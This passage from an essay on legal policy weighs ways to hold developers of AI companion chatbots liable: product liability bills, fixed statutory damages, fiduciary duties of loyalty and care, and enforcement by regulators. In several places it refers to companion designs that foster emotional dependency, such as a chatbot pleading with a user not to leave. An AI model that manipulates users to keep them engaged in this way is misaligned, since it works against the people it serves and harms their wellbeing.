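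Claimants would still have to prove proximate cause and, usually, carelessness, a broken promise or a defect. In a design case, they would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. The bill defines design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a company could not avoid liability by arguing that nobody had planned what the chatbot did. Nor could it use its terms of service to avoid liability. Beth would have more trouble with a claim about warnings, because a developer need not warn adults of an obvious risk, and the company would argue that everybody knows a companion app can be hard to stop using. For users under 18, the court would presume that the risk was not obvious. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, people would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.

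In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley compares chatbots to toys, asking why AI should be different if parents can sue when a defective toy car injures a child. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, argues in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* that clear liability would make safety a standard feature. The legal scholar Gordon-Tapiero also favors product liability in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, though according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026), she wants judges rather than Congress to apply it. An essay in Lawfare adds that a user's own contribution to the harm need not defeat such claims, since some courts have allowed them against social media companies.

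The toy comparison leaves out the main difficulty, which is that a chatbot, unlike a broken wheel, does its harm in words. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* treats as open the question of whether the First Amendment shields companies from tort claims over chatbots. The bill contains a finding that it does not implicate "expressive speech", but Congress cannot settle a constitutional question that way. Ramakrishnan objects to product liability because he thinks ordinary negligence suits general-purpose models better, being more flexible and taking more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. His objection is strongest for strict liability and does not apply to the bill's definition of harm, which a negligence statute could use equally well. A seriousness test like Canada's would make that definition easier to defend.

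A House Democrat has proposed a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Fixed sums

A statute could instead set a payment for each breach of a defined duty, as California's law on companion chatbots does. Beth would not have to put a dollar value on a lost year, and the company could predict what a breach would cost. The privacy scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove argued in 2022 that courts should not require proof of harm when a lawsuit aims to deter misconduct. That argument fits mild, widespread harm particularly well.

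The danger is that damages multiply across violations and plaintiffs. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that White Castle, a hamburger chain, had committed a separate violation each time it scanned an employee's fingerprint without proper consent. The company estimated its possible liability at more than $17 billion. The next year the state legislature limited each person to one recovery. The law professor Sheila Scheuerman had warned in 2009 that sums meant to make a small individual suit worthwhile become excessive when lawyers multiply them across a class.

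Limiting each person to one payment would reduce the problem but not solve it, since $1,000 for each of ten million users is still $10 billion. A lower sum for large classes would be more realistic. Legislators would also have to choose carefully which breach of duty triggers the payment. A fixed sum for a missing suicide protocol would not help Beth, who was never suicidal, and in federal court she would still need a concrete injury.

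### Duties of loyalty and care

Fiduciary law, which governs trustees, lawyers and others who must put somebody else's interests first, has long dealt with wrongs that cause no loss. In *Keech v. Sandford* (1726), a trustee held a market lease in trust for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee renewed it for himself. The child lost nothing, since he could not have renewed the lease, but the court made the trustee hand over the lease and the profits. A similar duty of loyalty on chatbot companies could cover manipulation that leaves its victim content, because the remedy would depend on what the company gained.

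In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries" for the people whose data they collect. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later argued for a duty of loyalty that would forbid companies from designing products that work against users who trust them. Huntington's *AI Companions and the Lessons of Family Law* (2025) draws on family law, which already intervenes in relationships where one party has power over the other. On product liability, according to Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, she builds on the work of the torts scholar Catherine Sharkey and thinks the law should account for the continuing emotional relationship between user and companion. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, advocate moving from "locks and blocks" to what they call relational accountability.

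Lina Khan and David Pozen replied to Balkin in 2019 that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and cannot easily serve users whose attention they sell. This is a serious objection to a general duty of loyalty, but it matters less for a narrow one, such as a ban on having a companion plead with a user not to leave, because directors must obey specific laws even when breaking them would earn shareholders more. Measuring the profit from a disloyal design would be harder. Beth used a free app, and the company may have gained only a few dollars' worth of data from her.

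A duty of care would require only reasonable precautions. In September 2026, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* reported that senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Despite its similar name, this duty would give Beth no claim. The draft might even leave users worse off. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that it would also override state AI laws, and the states have written most of the rules on companion chatbots.

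The Regulatory Review summarizes two other proposals, both modeled on medical regulation. Chinmayi Sharma would license AI engineers and hold them to something like malpractice standards, and Carolyn Wheeler would have the US Food and Drug Administration treat therapy chatbots as medical devices. Licensing engineers would take years, and it is unclear which of the hundreds of people who work on a model would be responsible for Aaron's illness. Wheeler's idea is more practical, but a company could avoid it by calling its product a friend instead of a therapist.

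### Public enforcement

Regulators and attorneys general can sue without finding anyone who meets an injury test, so they are best placed to deal with small harms to many people. They can also demand a change in design, which would do more for future users than a $5 check. Huntington thinks family law favors action by the states rather than Congress, and rules for minors, which the public accepts more readily than rules for adults. Legislators have largely taken that course. Virginia's General Assembly considered two chatbot bills in its last session, according to the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) from JCOTS, the state's technology commission. In the US Congress, a Senate bill, S. 4199, lists emotional dependency and compulsive use among minors as risks of chatbot design. Rules for minors would not help Beth, who is an adult.

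The law professor Margaret Lemos argued in 2012 that attorneys general who sue for their citizens can have conflicts of interest similar to those of lawyers in private class actions, while the citizens have fewer protections. An attorney general who is running for governor, for example, may prefer a quick settlement with a large headline figure. Ramakrishnan's warning about disclosure also applies to these suits, since a company has as much reason to hide its research from a prosecutor as from a plaintiff. Ramakrishnan concludes that, before anyone is hurt, government bodies or independent experts should check how developers investigate and reduce risks.

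Public enforcement also tends to focus on companies' public statements, as the states' suits against OpenAI did, because a false promise is easier to prove than a harmful design. A regulator with the power to inspect would not be limited in this way, because it could ask the company how many users talk for more than five hours a day and what its engineers did when they saw the figure. Neither enforcement nor inspection would compensate Aaron for the weeks of work he missed, so he would still need his own claim.
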